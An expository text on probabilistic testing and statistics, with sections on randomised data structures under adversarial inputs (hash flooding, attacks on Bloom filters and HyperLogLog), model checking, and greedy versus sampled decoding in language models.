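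Another of their generators produces heaps, which are trees in which no number is smaller than the one above it. Half the time it returns an empty tree. Otherwise it picks a number and calls itself twice to fill the two branches below. The proofs show that half of its outputs are empty, and so nearly useless for testing, and that its average running time is infinite, although it finishes with probability 1. Each call leads on average to one more call, so the expected number of calls is one at every level, and there is no limit to the number of levels. Sampling can't establish that the average is infinite, because any finite set of completed runs has a finite average.

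Such proofs can also set a lower limit on p for a whole class of inputs. Cedar is a language for rules about who may access what in cloud services. Its validator checks each rule once for every permitted combination of user type, action and resource type. Ng and colleagues proved that their generator produces more than one such combination at least 27% of the time, whenever its settings allow it. The chance that 100 independent tests include no case with more than one combination is therefore at most 0.73^100, or about 2 in 100 trillion. A fault may still affect only a few inputs in that class, and no proof about the generator alone can show how many.

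Ng and colleagues also tested Strata, a language that a large technology company uses to prove properties of programs. They checked 157 properties and found 37 bugs, some of them while proving their generators correct. One bug stopped users from defining certain functions if the name of a type began with "s", because Strata parsed "<s" as a less-than sign.

### Properties written by a language model

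Programmers often find that the hardest part of property-based testing is thinking of good properties. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, gave this job to an AI agent that used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1. They instructed it to work in six steps:

1. Identify the code to test.
2. Read the code and its documentation.
3. Propose properties that the code or documentation clearly supports.
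4. Write Hypothesis tests for them.
5. Run the tests and decide whether each failure is a real bug or a mistake in the test.
6. Write a report on each real bug.

The agent worked through 933 modules from 100 Python packages and produced 984 bug reports for about $5,500. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the reports and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 44% to be false alarms (95% confidence interval 30% to 58%). They judged 32% of the reviewed reports to be both valid and worth reporting to the developers.

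The share of false alarms is probably higher among all 984 reports than in the sample, because the researchers sampled only from the 80% that Claude had scored highest. The reviewers often disagreed before they discussed their verdicts. The best reports were valid more often. Under a later scoring scheme, 21 received full marks, and 18 of those were valid. The researchers sent five bugs to developers, who accepted fixes for three. One was in a NumPy function that draws random numbers from a distribution with no negative values. Rounding errors sometimes made it return a negative number.

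A false alarm can come from a real counterexample to a property that the program was not meant to have. For instance, the agent assumed that a function that calculates the date of Easter should always return a Sunday. It found that the function returned other days for some years in the older Julian calendar, but the developers replied that they had intended this.

Taking properties from the code can also hide bugs, because if a program applies the wrong rule consistently, a test based on that rule will pass. In *Spec-Driven PBT*, Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) therefore had an agent write properties from a product's written requirements before it looked at the code. They compared it with an agent that saw only the code, using 25 AI-written applications. Together the agents found 169 candidate bugs, but only 70 of these were found by both.

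False alarms were much rarer here. An AI reviewer linked 193 of the first agent's 204 failing tests to a bug, and 186 of the second agent's 193. However, people checked only 25 of the bugs, and new applications may simply contain more real bugs than established packages. In a separate trial with 365 planted bugs, the agents found 88% and 85% of them.

### Programs that are themselves random

If the program itself makes random choices, the tester has to run each input more than once, and p becomes the probability that a single run on that input goes wrong.

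When the variation comes from the order of simultaneous tasks, testers can choose the order at random in a way that guarantees a minimum probability of triggering a given fault. Probabilistic Concurrency Testing, a 2010 method described on emptysqua.re, gives the tasks random priorities, always runs the highest-priority task that is ready, and drops the running task to a low priority at a few random moments. If a program has n tasks and k steps, and a fault appears whenever d particular ordering conditions hold, each run triggers the fault with probability at least 1/(n × k^(d−1)).

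For example, the race over a shared counter needs two conditions, because each task has to read the counter before the other writes to it. With two tasks and 1,000 steps, each run has at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of exposing the fault. About 6,000 clean runs would therefore rule it out with 95% confidence.

Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo (2025), in *ProbTest*, address programs that draw random numbers. Their tool takes an ordinary unit test and two extra numbers: p, the highest acceptable rate of violations, and ε, the acceptable chance of missing a program that exceeds it. It then works as follows:

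1. Find the smallest k for which (1 − p)^k + p^k is less than ε.
2. Run the test up to k times, with fresh random draws each time.
3. If any run violates the test's condition, stop and report a failure.
4. If all k runs satisfy the condition, report a pass.

The formula comes from the coupon collector's problem of how many random draws it takes to collect every kind of coupon. Here the two kinds are runs that satisfy the condition and runs that violate it. The first term is the chance that none of the k runs violates the condition, and the second is the chance that all of them do, which is negligible when p is small.

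In the paper's main example, a program starts at position 0 and takes 20 random steps, each one up or down by 1. The test checks that it finishes below 10. The tester wants this to happen at least 99% of the time, so p = 0.01, and accepts ε = 0.02. ProbTest runs the program 390 times because 390 is the smallest n for which 0.99^n is below 0.02. With ε = 0.05 it would need 299 runs for p = 0.01 and 2,995 for p = 0.001, close to the 300 and 3,000 given by the 3/n rule.

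### What the 98% means

This test has a 98% chance of exposing a program that violates the condition in 1% of runs, which does not mean that a program that passes has a 98% chance of being right. Christensen and colleagues explain this correctly in their example, but they write in their introduction that if every run passes, "the property holds with probability 1 − ε".

As with numbers that pass a primality test, the chance that a passing program is good depends on where the candidates came from. Suppose 10 programs out of 1,000 never violate the condition and the other 990 violate it in 1% of runs. If the 10 good programs and about 20 of the faulty ones pass, a passing program has only a 1 in 3 chance of being good.

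A failed test can also mislead. If the program should never reach 10, a single violation shows that it is wrong, so ProbTest is a good way to check requirements of this kind. It is a poor way to check the requirement in the example, which allows violations in up to 1% of runs. A program with a violation rate of 0.5% meets that requirement but has an 86% chance of failing the test, because a single violation in 390 runs is enough to fail.

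Christensen and colleagues planted eight bugs in a randomised data structure and set ε to 0.05. ProbTest found each bug in at least 95.5% of 1,000 trials. They could set p accurately because they had calculated the probability of the rarest structure the program could build. A tester who has to guess p may guess too high and run the test too few times.

### Estimating a probability by simulation

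A tester has to count violations to find out whether their rate is above or below 1%. Statistical model checking does this for models of random systems, such as network protocols or machines whose parts fail at random. It simulates the system many times and reports a range that should contain the true probability of a violation. The same statistics apply to runs of a real program.

By a formula usually named after the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) runs are enough to estimate a probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ. For an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, this is ln 40 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs. (Christensen and colleagues quote the same formula but give a figure above 70,000, which doesn't follow from it.) Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

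Hoeffding's formula gives a larger number of runs than necessary, because it uses a simple upper limit on the chance of an unrepresentative sample. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact chance. The number of violations follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. The lower end of a 95% interval is the violation rate that would produce a count at least as high as the observed one 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate that would produce a count at least as low 2.5% of the time.

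Three violations in 1,000 runs give an interval from about 0.06% to 0.87%, so the tester can conclude that the rate is below 1%. Ten violations give about 0.48% to 1.83%, so the tester can't tell whether the rate is below 1%. If there are no violations and the tester wants only an upper limit, the Clopper–Pearson method gives the 3/n rule. The method never needs more than 9,701 runs to estimate the rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, about half as many as Hoeffding's inequality requires.

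Many tools report confidence levels that their methods do not achieve. The usual textbook 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If 100 runs produce no violations, both the observed rate and its standard error are zero, so the interval contains only zero. When the true rate is 1%, this happens 37% of the time, so the interval misses the true rate at least 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

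Estimates of averages can be wrong in the same way. Budde and colleagues simulated a model in which a large reward occurs about once in 1,000 runs. With 500 runs, the textbook 95% confidence interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time, because most sets of 500 runs did not include the reward.

In a survey of existing tools, the default method for estimating probabilities had a proven guarantee in five of the eight tools that let users fix the number of runs, but in only two of the ten that could set the number automatically to reach a given precision.

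Many of these tools recalculate the interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. This is risky because an unusual series of early runs can both distort the estimate and make the interval misleadingly narrow. Even the Clopper–Pearson interval loses its guarantee when used this way. Calculating the number of runs beforehand avoids the problem.

Another solution is the sequential probability ratio test, which is designed to stop early and decides whether a probability is above or below a threshold. *Statistical Model Checking*, a manual page for the widely used model checker PRISM, lists it as one of four methods. The user chooses an indifference region around the threshold, within which either answer is acceptable.

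Suppose the threshold is 1% and the region runs from 0.5% to 1.5%. The test keeps a score of how much better one end of the region fits the results than the other. Each clean run (one without a violation) moves the score about 0.0101 towards 0.5%, and each violation moves it about 1.10 towards 1.5%, so one violation cancels out about 109 clean runs. If the user accepts a 5% chance of each kind of error, the test stops when the score reaches about 2.94 in either direction. So 292 clean runs in a row are enough to decide that the rate is low, while three violations in the first 37 runs are enough to decide that it is high.

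### Calculating a probability from a model

If the model is small enough, a computer can calculate the probability without sampling. This is called probabilistic model checking, and it is the main purpose of PRISM. The user describes the system's possible states and the probability of each move between them, then asks, for example, how likely the system is to fail within ten steps.

For the 20-step random walk, the exact calculation starts with probability 1 at position 0. At each step, half of every position's probability moves up by one and half moves down. After 20 steps, the positions from 10 upwards have a total probability of 21,700/1,048,576, or about 2.07%. Even a correctly programmed walk therefore breaks the 99% requirement in the ProbTest example, and 390 runs would almost certainly reveal this. The exact calculation takes a few hundred additions, whereas by Hoeffding's formula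 a simulation would need about 184 million runs to get within 0.01 percentage points of the true probability.

For questions with no time limit, the checker solves equations instead. The probability of eventually reaching a goal from one state is the average of the probabilities from the possible next states, weighted by how likely each move is. PRISM's manual includes a walk over 11 positions that reaches the end with probability 1, which the program can verify but a simulation can't, because a simulation has to stop after a limited number of steps. PRISM's own simulator reports an error if a run reaches 10,000 steps without an answer.

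The main obstacle to probabilistic model checking is the number of states. A system of 20 parts, each with ten possible states, has 10^20 combinations, which is far too many to list, whereas a simulation only has to store the current one. Another limitation is that the result applies to the model, which may differ from the real program. Checkers also often solve the equations by repeated approximation, and Budde and colleagues note that a common rule for when to stop could give arbitrarily wrong answers, though researchers have since fixed this in many settings.

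Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) ran into the same obstacle when they applied the method to language models in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*. A model can choose from thousands of tokens, which are words or word fragments, at every step. Their tool, LLMChecker, keeps only the most likely tokens, for example enough to cover 90% of the probability, and groups the rest together. It then calculates how likely the remaining texts are to have some property, such as biased wording. But if each step keeps exactly 90%, the texts that remain after ten tokens have a total probability of only 35%. The calculation is exact for those texts but doesn't cover the other 65%.

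Sometimes the user doesn't know the probabilities in the model. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, estimate each one from samples, put an interval around it, and calculate the range of answers that these intervals allow. If one face of a possibly loaded die doesn't come up in five throws, Hoeffding's formula gives 90% confidence that its probability is at most 0.55, while the Clopper–Pearson method lowers that limit to 0.45. A model may contain thousands of such estimates, so each interval needs a much higher confidence than the final answer. Using better intervals and the model's structure reduced the number of samples needed by up to a factor of 100.

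### Choices without probabilities

Model-checking specialists use "nondeterministic" more narrowly than test engineers do. They apply it only to a choice whose outcomes have no probabilities in the model, perhaps because the choice depends on an unknown scheduler, user or attacker. They call a coin toss probabilistic, because each outcome has a probability. A model that contains both kinds of choice is a Markov decision process.

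Such a model has no single probability of failure until we choose a strategy, also called an adversary, which is a rule for making all the open choices. PRISM's *Adversaries* explains that the checker can compute the highest or lowest probability across all possible strategies. A cautious engineer would use the highest probability of failure.

Suppose a program sends a request and retries once if it fails. For each attempt, an unknown scheduler picks either server A, which fails 1% of the time, or server B, which fails 5% of the time. If the scheduler always picks A, both attempts fail 0.01% of the time. If it always picks B, both fail 0.25% of the time, which is the worst case.

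A simulator has to make the choice. PRISM's simulator picks evenly between the options and displays a warning, so in this example its estimates would settle around 0.09%. If the program has to fail less than 0.1% of the time, the simulation suggests that it meets this requirement, however many runs the user adds, even though in the worst case it does not.

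## Randomised data structures and the inputs that break their guarantees

A data structure is a way of arranging data in memory so that a program can store and find items quickly. Many data structures use random choices, and their guarantees assume that whoever supplies the data doesn't know what those choices were. In some structures these choices affect only the speed, while in others they also affect the answer.

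### When chance affects only speed

Random pivots change how long quicksort takes but never the order it produces. Chance also affects the speed but not the results of a skip list, which keeps items sorted as new ones arrive. A skip list is a chain of items with faster lanes above it. Each new item joins the bottom lane, and the program tosses a coin to decide whether it also joins the next lane up, repeating this until it gets tails. Each lane therefore holds about half as many items as the one below. A search starts in the top lane and drops down a lane whenever the next item would be too far along. Finding one item among a million takes about 40 steps on average, and more if the tosses were unlucky.

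Hash tables are far more common. A hash table has a row of buckets and a hash function, which turns any item into a number that looks random. The program uses this number to choose a bucket for the item and to find it again later. If a million items are spread over a million buckets, the program usually compares only one or two of them per lookup. If they all land in one bucket, it may have to search all million.

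Traditional hash tables use a fixed hash function with no randomness, and the programmer assumes that the data is independent of it. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, broke this assumption in Perl. In half an hour of searching, they found 46 short strings that return the hash function's internal state to its starting value of zero. Joining any three of these also returns the state to zero, which gave them 46^3, or 97,336, strings with the same hash value.

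Perl 5.6.1 took 6,506 seconds, nearly two hours, to insert about 90,000 of these strings, because it compared each new string with all the earlier ones, making about four billion comparisons in total. Perl 5.8.0, which had a different hash function, took less than two seconds on the same file. A file built for version 5.8.0 had the opposite effect, so each file slowed only the version whose hash function it targeted.

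The attack also works over a network. Bro, an intrusion-detection program, normally processed about 1,200 packets per second, but only 24 when all the packets landed in one bucket. An attacker sending 16 kilobits per second, less than a dial-up modem could carry, made Bro miss 71% of its incoming traffic.

Programmers can prevent this by making the hash function depend on a secret key that the program draws at random when it starts. In universal hashing, which Carter and Wegman introduced in 1979, the program multiplies each byte of an item by a different secret number, adds the results to a secret constant, and takes the remainder after dividing by a large prime. For any two different items, the chance of getting the same hash value is then below a small known limit. Crosby and Wallach's fastest version processed 33 megabytes per second on large data sets, compared with 50 for the crudest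 function they tested.

A cryptographic hash function without a key does not stop an attacker from choosing inputs that collide in a hash table. Two inputs with the same full output are hard to find, but the table uses only enough of the output to pick a bucket. With MD5 as the hash function and about 512,000 buckets, a computer of the time could find five colliding inputs per second.

### Bloom filters

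A hash table stores the items themselves. A Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom introduced in 1970, saves memory by storing only a row of m bits, all of which start at 0. It can tell a program whether an item is in a set, with some chance of error. It uses k hash functions, each of which turns an item into a position in the row:

1. To insert an item, the program computes its k positions and sets those bits to 1.
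2. To look up an item, the program computes its k positions and reads those bits. If any of them is 0, the item is absent. If all of them are 1, the item is probably present.

Suppose a filter has 16 bits and two hash functions. Inserting "ann" sets bits 3 and 11, and inserting "bob" sets bits 6 and 14. If "cat" hashes to positions 3 and 9, the program finds a 0 at position 9 and correctly answers that "cat" is absent. If "dan" hashes to positions 6 and 11, the program finds two 1s and wrongly answers that "dan" is present, which is called a false positive.

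A Bloom filter never misses an inserted item, because insertion sets all the item's bits to 1 and nothing changes them back. Its error is therefore one-sided, meaning that only the answer "present" can be wrong.

To calculate how often that happens, suppose the program has inserted n items. It has set a bit kn times, and each time it had a 1 − 1/m chance of leaving a given bit alone. The bit is therefore still 0 with probability (1 − 1/m)^(kn), which is about e^(−kn/m). An absent item is a false positive if all k of its bits are 1, so the false-positive rate is about (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

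In a Bloom filter with 10 bits per item and 7 hash functions, kn/m is 0.7 and each bit has about a 0.503 chance of being 1. The false-positive rate is 0.503^7, or about 0.8%. A million web addresses then take 1.25 megabytes, however long they are. If two million addresses are added to a filter of that size, the rate rises to about 14%.

The 0.8% is the probability, over the choice of hash functions, that an absent item picked in advance is a false positive. Once the hash functions are fixed, looking up the same item always gives the same answer, so repeating the lookup can't reduce the error.

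### Estimating counts

HyperLogLog estimates how many different items a program has processed, such as visitors to a website. The program hashes each item to a string of bits and uses some of them to choose one of m registers, which are small counters. It then counts the zeros at the start of the remaining bits and adds one, so 00010101 gives 4. Each register keeps the highest value it has received.

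Half of all items give the value 1, a quarter give 2, and about one in a thousand gives 10. A register that contains 10 has therefore probably received around a thousand different items. Repeated items don't change the register, because the same item always has the same hash. If register i of m contains cᵢ, the estimate is αm² / Σᵢ 2^(−cᵢ), where α is a known correction factor.

A single register gives a very rough estimate, but using m registers reduces the standard error to about 1.04/√m of the true count. The database Redis uses 16,384 registers, which gives a standard error of 0.81%. The registers take 12 kilobytes regardless of the number of items, whereas storing a billion user IDs exactly would take about 12 gigabytes, according to the Redis guide *Probabilistic Data Structures*. If a million different people visit a site, the estimate has about a 95% chance of being within 16,000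 of the right number. The estimate can be too high or too low, and the probability is again over the choice of hash function.

A sketch is a small summary of a large data set. A Count-Min sketch estimates how often each item has occurred. It has d rows of w counters, and each row has its own hash function. When an item arrives, the program adds 1 to the counter that the hash function selects in each row. To estimate an item's count, it reads the item's d counters and takes the smallest value. Other items may have increased these counters, but nothing has decreased them, so the estimate can be too high but never too low.

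The user chooses an error ε and a probability δ, and the sketch uses w = e/ε counters per row and d = ln(1/δ) rows, both rounded up. After N insertions, other items have added an average of at most N/w ≤ εN/e to a given counter. The chance that they have added more than εN, which is e times this bound, is at most 1/e. The estimate is more than εN too high only if this happens in every row, which has probability at most (1/e)^d ≤ δ. This probability is over the choice of the d hash functions.

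With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the sketch needs five rows of 2,719 counters. After a million insertions, an estimate has at least a 99% chance of being at most 1,000 too high. That is accurate enough for an item that occurred 50,000 times, but useless for one that occurred ten times.

### What the guarantees assume about the inputs

Many programs use the same hash functions in every copy. Redis computes the positions in its Bloom filters from a fixed seed, so two Redis servers that receive the same items build identical filters, with the same false positives. The fixed seed makes the filters deterministic but no more accurate. It also removes the random choice behind the 0.8% figure, which then depends on the inputs being unrelated to the hash function, just as the file checker that always reads the first 100 blocks depends on the damage being in random places.

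Drawing the hash functions at random may not help if someone can choose inputs after seeing earlier answers. Naor and Yogev (2014), in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, describe this situation as a game:

1. An attacker chooses the set of items to store.
2. The program makes its random choices and builds the filter.
3. The attacker looks up t items, choosing each one after seeing the answers so far.
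4. The attacker names an item they haven't looked up, and wins if it is a false positive.

The filter is resilient if the attacker's chance of winning is at most ε. An ordinary Bloom filter with public hash functions is not resilient, because the attacker learns from each positive answer that k bits at known positions are 1. Once they have found enough of these bits, they can pick new items whose bits are all 1 without querying the filter for them.

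Naor and Yogev give the example of a mail server that uses a Bloom filter to store a list of trusted senders. Spammers can send messages to their own accounts, see which ones the server marks as spam, and work out many other addresses that will get through. If a web server uses a Bloom filter to decide whether to search its disk for a page, attackers can infer the filter's answers from how long the server takes to reply. They can then request pages that cause a useless disk search almost every time.

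### Attacks on Redis

*Probabilistic Data Structures in the Wild*, by Filić, Hofmann and colleagues, describes ten attacks on four of Redis's data structures. All four used fast hash functions from the MurmurHash family, which are easy to reverse, so an attacker can quickly construct an item with any chosen hash value. To make a Bloom filter report an item as present when nobody has inserted it, the attacker computes the item's positions in the filter, then builds and inserts one other item for each position. If the filter uses seven hash functions, this takes at most seven insertions.

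The table shows the effects of some of the other attacks.

| Structure | Normal behaviour | Behaviour under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom filter set for 2% false positives | About 1% when full | 8% to 11% when full |
| Cuckoo filter | Accepts billions of items | Refuses all new items after about 8,500 insertions |
| Count-Min sketch, 4 rows of 1,024 counters | 98% chance of overestimating by at most 0.27% of insertions | An item nobody inserted seems to make up 25% of the attacker's insertions |
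| Top-K, tested on *War and Peace* | Lists the 20 most frequent words | Lists none of them |

Like a Bloom filter, a Cuckoo filter tests whether an item is in a set, but it stores a short fingerprint of each item so that programs can delete items. An attacker can therefore make the filter miss a stored item by deleting a different item with the same fingerprint and position. The figure of 8,500 insertions is for a filter that refuses duplicates. If the filter accepts them and has four slots in each bucket, inserting one item 249 times is enough to block it.

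The researchers reported their findings to Redis in April 2024. Redis disputed that its data structures should be judged by how they perform under attack, although people also use Redis to detect intruders. It said it would consider random seeds, other hash functions and warnings in its documentation, but gave no dates.

Reviriego and Ting (2020), in *Security of HyperLogLog (HLL) Cardinality Estimation*, had already made Redis's HyperLogLog undercount without using knowledge of its hash function. They inserted 250,000 different items one at a time and kept only those that didn't raise the estimate. They repeated this with the remaining items until they had 74,390, which Redis counted as 15,780. The estimate was 79% too low, an error nearly 100 times the standard error. An attacker could prepare such a list on their own copy of a network monitor, then open 74,390 connections that the real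 monitor would count as fewer than 16,000.

An attacker who knows the hash function can do even better by using only items whose hashes start with 1. Half of all items qualify, and none can raise a register above 1. Paterson and Raynal (2021) showed in *HyperLogLog* that an attacker who knows the sketch's internals can make the estimate exponentially smaller than the true count. *HyperLogLog (HLL) Security* (2020) reports that an attacker can also make the estimate as high as they like with only as many items as there are registers.

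Estimates can also go wrong when nobody intends any harm. Ahmadian and Cohen (2024), in *Unmasking Vulnerabilities*, used HyperLogLog to estimate the sizes of many random halves of a pool of items. They scored each item by the average estimate for the halves that contained it, then built a new set from the items at one end of the ranking. HyperLogLog's estimate for this set was 40% too high or too low, depending on which end they used. They needed only four times as many queries as there were registers, and no query depended on earlier answers. A program that searches for, say, the group of customers with the highest estimated number of contacts could make the same kind of selection by accident.

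### Secret keys and their costs

Naor and Yogev proved that a secret key can protect a Bloom filter. The program encrypts each item with the key before inserting it or looking it up, so an attacker who sees the answers for some items learns nothing useful about others. The only extra memory is for the key, which might be 128 bits. Their version was about as fast as ordinary Bloom filters, because modern processors have built-in instructions for the encryption method it uses.

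Naor and Yogev also proved that some cryptography is necessary. If one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, did not exist, an attacker with realistic computing power could defeat any Bloom filter that uses less memory than storing the items exactly. Some filters are secure even against attackers with unlimited computing power, but only for a limited number of lookups, and Naor and Yogev's version needs extra memory in proportion to that number.

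The protection covers only items that the attacker hasn't looked up yet. Someone who tries 10,000 addresses on a filter with a 0.8% error rate will find about 80 that pass, and can keep using those addresses until the system blocks them.

Keys can add more overhead in other settings. Filić and colleagues cite a proof that covers a broad range of attacks on Bloom filters but requires about twice the memory. They also cite measurements in which SipHash, a fast keyed function, took about twice as long as a version of MurmurHash.

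The main drawback of keyed hashing in HyperLogLog is that it makes results harder to combine. If two servers use the same hash function, a program can merge their sketches by taking the higher value for each register, which counts a visitor to both servers only once. With keyed hashing, this works only if the servers share a key, so every server has to keep the same secret. *Mitigation strategies*, a page on desfontain.es, points out that changing the key means recomputing all the old sketches from the original data, so the operator has to keep that data.

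Reviriego and Ting suggest running two sketches on each server, one with a private key and one without. The servers merge the unkeyed sketches as usual, but if a server's two estimates differ by too much, it treats this as an attack and uses only the keyed estimate. With 1,024 registers in each sketch, the difference has a standard deviation of about 4.6%, so they set the limit at 23% to make false alarms very rare. This doubles the work and memory, and a small enough manipulation would go undetected.

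Even a secret key may not protect a sketch if attackers can see its estimates. Ahmadian and Cohen's attack uses only the estimates, so it works whether or not the hash function has a key. They also proved that no method of calculating the estimate can protect a sketch with k registers from an attacker who makes somewhat more than k² queries. The attacker needs estimates for many different sets that all use the same hash function, which servers provide when they share a key to merge their sketches. Count-Min sketches have a similar weakness. Filić and colleagues report that attackers could cause huge errors even when the hash functions had secret keys and the counters were hidden.

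### Algorithms that withstand adaptive inputs

A streaming algorithm processes items one at a time without storing them all. An adversarially robust one keeps its guarantee even if each new item depends on all the earlier answers. The obvious way to achieve this is to use a new sketch for every answer, but a million answers would then need a million sketches. In *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (2020), Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues describe a cheaper method called sketch switching:

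1. Run several independent sketches on the same stream of items.
2. Publish an estimate from one of them, and keep publishing the same number as long as it is within, say, 10% of that sketch's current estimate.
3. When it is no longer close enough, publish a new estimate, retire that sketch and switch to the next one.

An attacker learns little from a number that rarely changes, and each time it changes, the method retires the sketch that caused the change. A count that rises from one to a million in steps of 10% changes about 145 times, so the method needs about that many sketches. With steps of 1%, it would need nearly 1,400.

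Newer methods are much more efficient when the stream only adds items. A framework in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) increases memory only by factors that grow roughly with the logarithms of the problem's size and the required precision.

If the stream can also delete items, the count can rise and fall repeatedly, which could use up the sketches quickly. Memory that grows with a power of the logarithm of the stream's length is enough for inputs chosen in advance, but robust algorithms needed memory that grew with a power of the length itself, according to *Robust Streaming Against Low-Memory Adversaries* (2025). *Adversarial Robustness for Small Frequency Moments and a Weak Equivalence Theorem* (2026) notes that earlier robust algorithms that used less memory than the stream could count distinct items only to within a constant factor.

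### When an approximate answer is safe to act on

Programmers can often arrange for errors to do little harm. Many databases keep a Bloom filter in fast memory and the items on a slower disk. If the filter reports that an item is absent, which is always correct, the program skips the disk. If the filter reports that the item is present, the program reads the disk to check. If each read takes 10 milliseconds, a million lookups of absent items would take nearly three hours of disk time without the filter, but about 80 seconds with a filter that has a 0.8% false-positive rate.

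The filter and disk together always give the right answer, so chance affects only their speed, as with a hash table. An attacker who fills the filter with 1s can slow lookups but can't make them wrong. However, an attacker who can delete items from a Cuckoo filter may cause it to miss items that are on the disk. The mail server with the list of trusted senders can also give wrong answers unless it checks each positive answer against the full list.

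A Count-Min sketch can be used in a similar way, because its estimates are never too low. Suppose a network operator wants to find every address that sent more than 10,000 packets. All of them will have estimates above 10,000, so the operator only has to use the traffic log to recount the addresses with estimates above that threshold. An attacker can cause the operator to recount other addresses too, but can't keep any address that sent more than 10,000 packets off the list.

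HyperLogLog's estimates can be too high or too low. An error of 0.81% hardly matters to a website estimating how many readers it had last month. But if an alarm goes off when the estimate shows that one machine has contacted more than 1,000 others, an attacker has a reason to push the estimate down. The operator should then count exactly, or use a sketch with a secret key and keep its estimates private.

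## Greedy decoding and sampling in language models

A programmer who sets up a Bloom filter can calculate how often its random choices will produce a wrong answer. A language model may also make a random choice at every word, but nobody can calculate from its probabilities how often the finished answer will be wrong, because they only describe which words are likely to come next.

### From a prompt to probabilities

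A language model's vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens (words or word fragments), usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The model uses the text so far to compute a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, each standing for an action: look up the order, escalate the case, ask a question, or deny the request. Suppose the tokens' scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Raising e to these powers gives 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to 19.13. Dividing each number by this total gives probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%.

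A procedure called a decoder picks one token and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities from the longer text, and the process repeats until the decoder picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which depends on the prompt and the tokens before it:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

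With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible continuations of 20 tokens. A decoder can't compare them all, so it builds a single answer one token at a time.

### How decoders choose

Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest probability, so the support agent would look up the order every time. If two tokens tie, the program follows a fixed rule, such as taking the one that comes first in the vocabulary.

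Sampling picks each token with the probability the model assigns it. The program lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and draws a random number. In the example, any number below 0.637 selects "look up", and the next stretch, up to 0.839, selects "escalate", so a draw of 0.7 escalates the case. The draws usually come from a pseudorandom number generator, so the same seed and the same probabilities give the same tokens.

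Three settings change the probabilities before the draw. The first is temperature, T, which divides every score:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

A low temperature moves probability towards the top token, and a high one spreads it out. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so programs usually use greedy decoding for that setting. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that temperature changes how the decoder uses the model's scores without changing the model.

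Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches p. Both methods then divide the probability of each kept token by the total for all kept tokens, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

| Setting | Look up | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
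| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| T = 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| T = 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| T = 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| T = 1, top-k with k = 2 | 76.0% | 24.0% | 0% | 0% |
| T = 1, top-p with p = 0.9 | 64.9% | 20.6% | 14.5% | 0% |

Removing improbable tokens matters most in long answers. If each draw has a 1% chance of picking a token that spoils the answer, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one such token. Top-p adapts better than top-k to how concentrated the probabilities are. When one token has a probability of 95%, top-p with p = 0.9 keeps only that token, whereas top-k with k = 2 also keeps the second most likely token.

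### What greedy decoding does not guarantee

Researchers often choose greedy decoding because they expect it to be more reliable. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) uses it throughout for this reason and describes incorrect output as a risk of sampling but not of greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding doesn't guarantee the most probable answer. Suppose an answer has two tokens. The first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. The best continuation after A has probability 0.4, and the best one after B has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks A first, so its answer has probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while the best answer that starts with B has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

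The most probable text can also express an improbable answer, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. If a wrong answer has one wording with probability 0.3, and the right answer has seven wordings with probability 0.1 each, the most probable text is wrong even though the right answer has a total probability of 0.7.

A probable answer need not be true. Training adjusts a model to give high probability to the kind of text in its training data, so high probability means "typical, not correct", as Aboulalaâ (2026) writes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. Suppose a question has a one-token answer, and the model gives the wrong answer probability 0.6 and the right one 0.4. Greedy decoding is then always wrong, while sampling at temperature 1 is right 40% of the time. If the probabilities are reversed, greedy decoding is always right, while sampling is right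 60% of the time.

Greedy decoding does better than sampling on single answers when the model's top choice is usually right. In *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026), Phi-4 had to write nested expressions out as text and then recover them. It succeeded 35.7% of the time with greedy decoding, 30.7% at temperature 0.4 and 13.9% at temperature 1. With five levels of nesting, success fell from 34.6% to 12.7% as temperature rose, while with two levels it stayed between 53% and 63%. This would be expected if each extra token gave sampling another chance to introduce an error.

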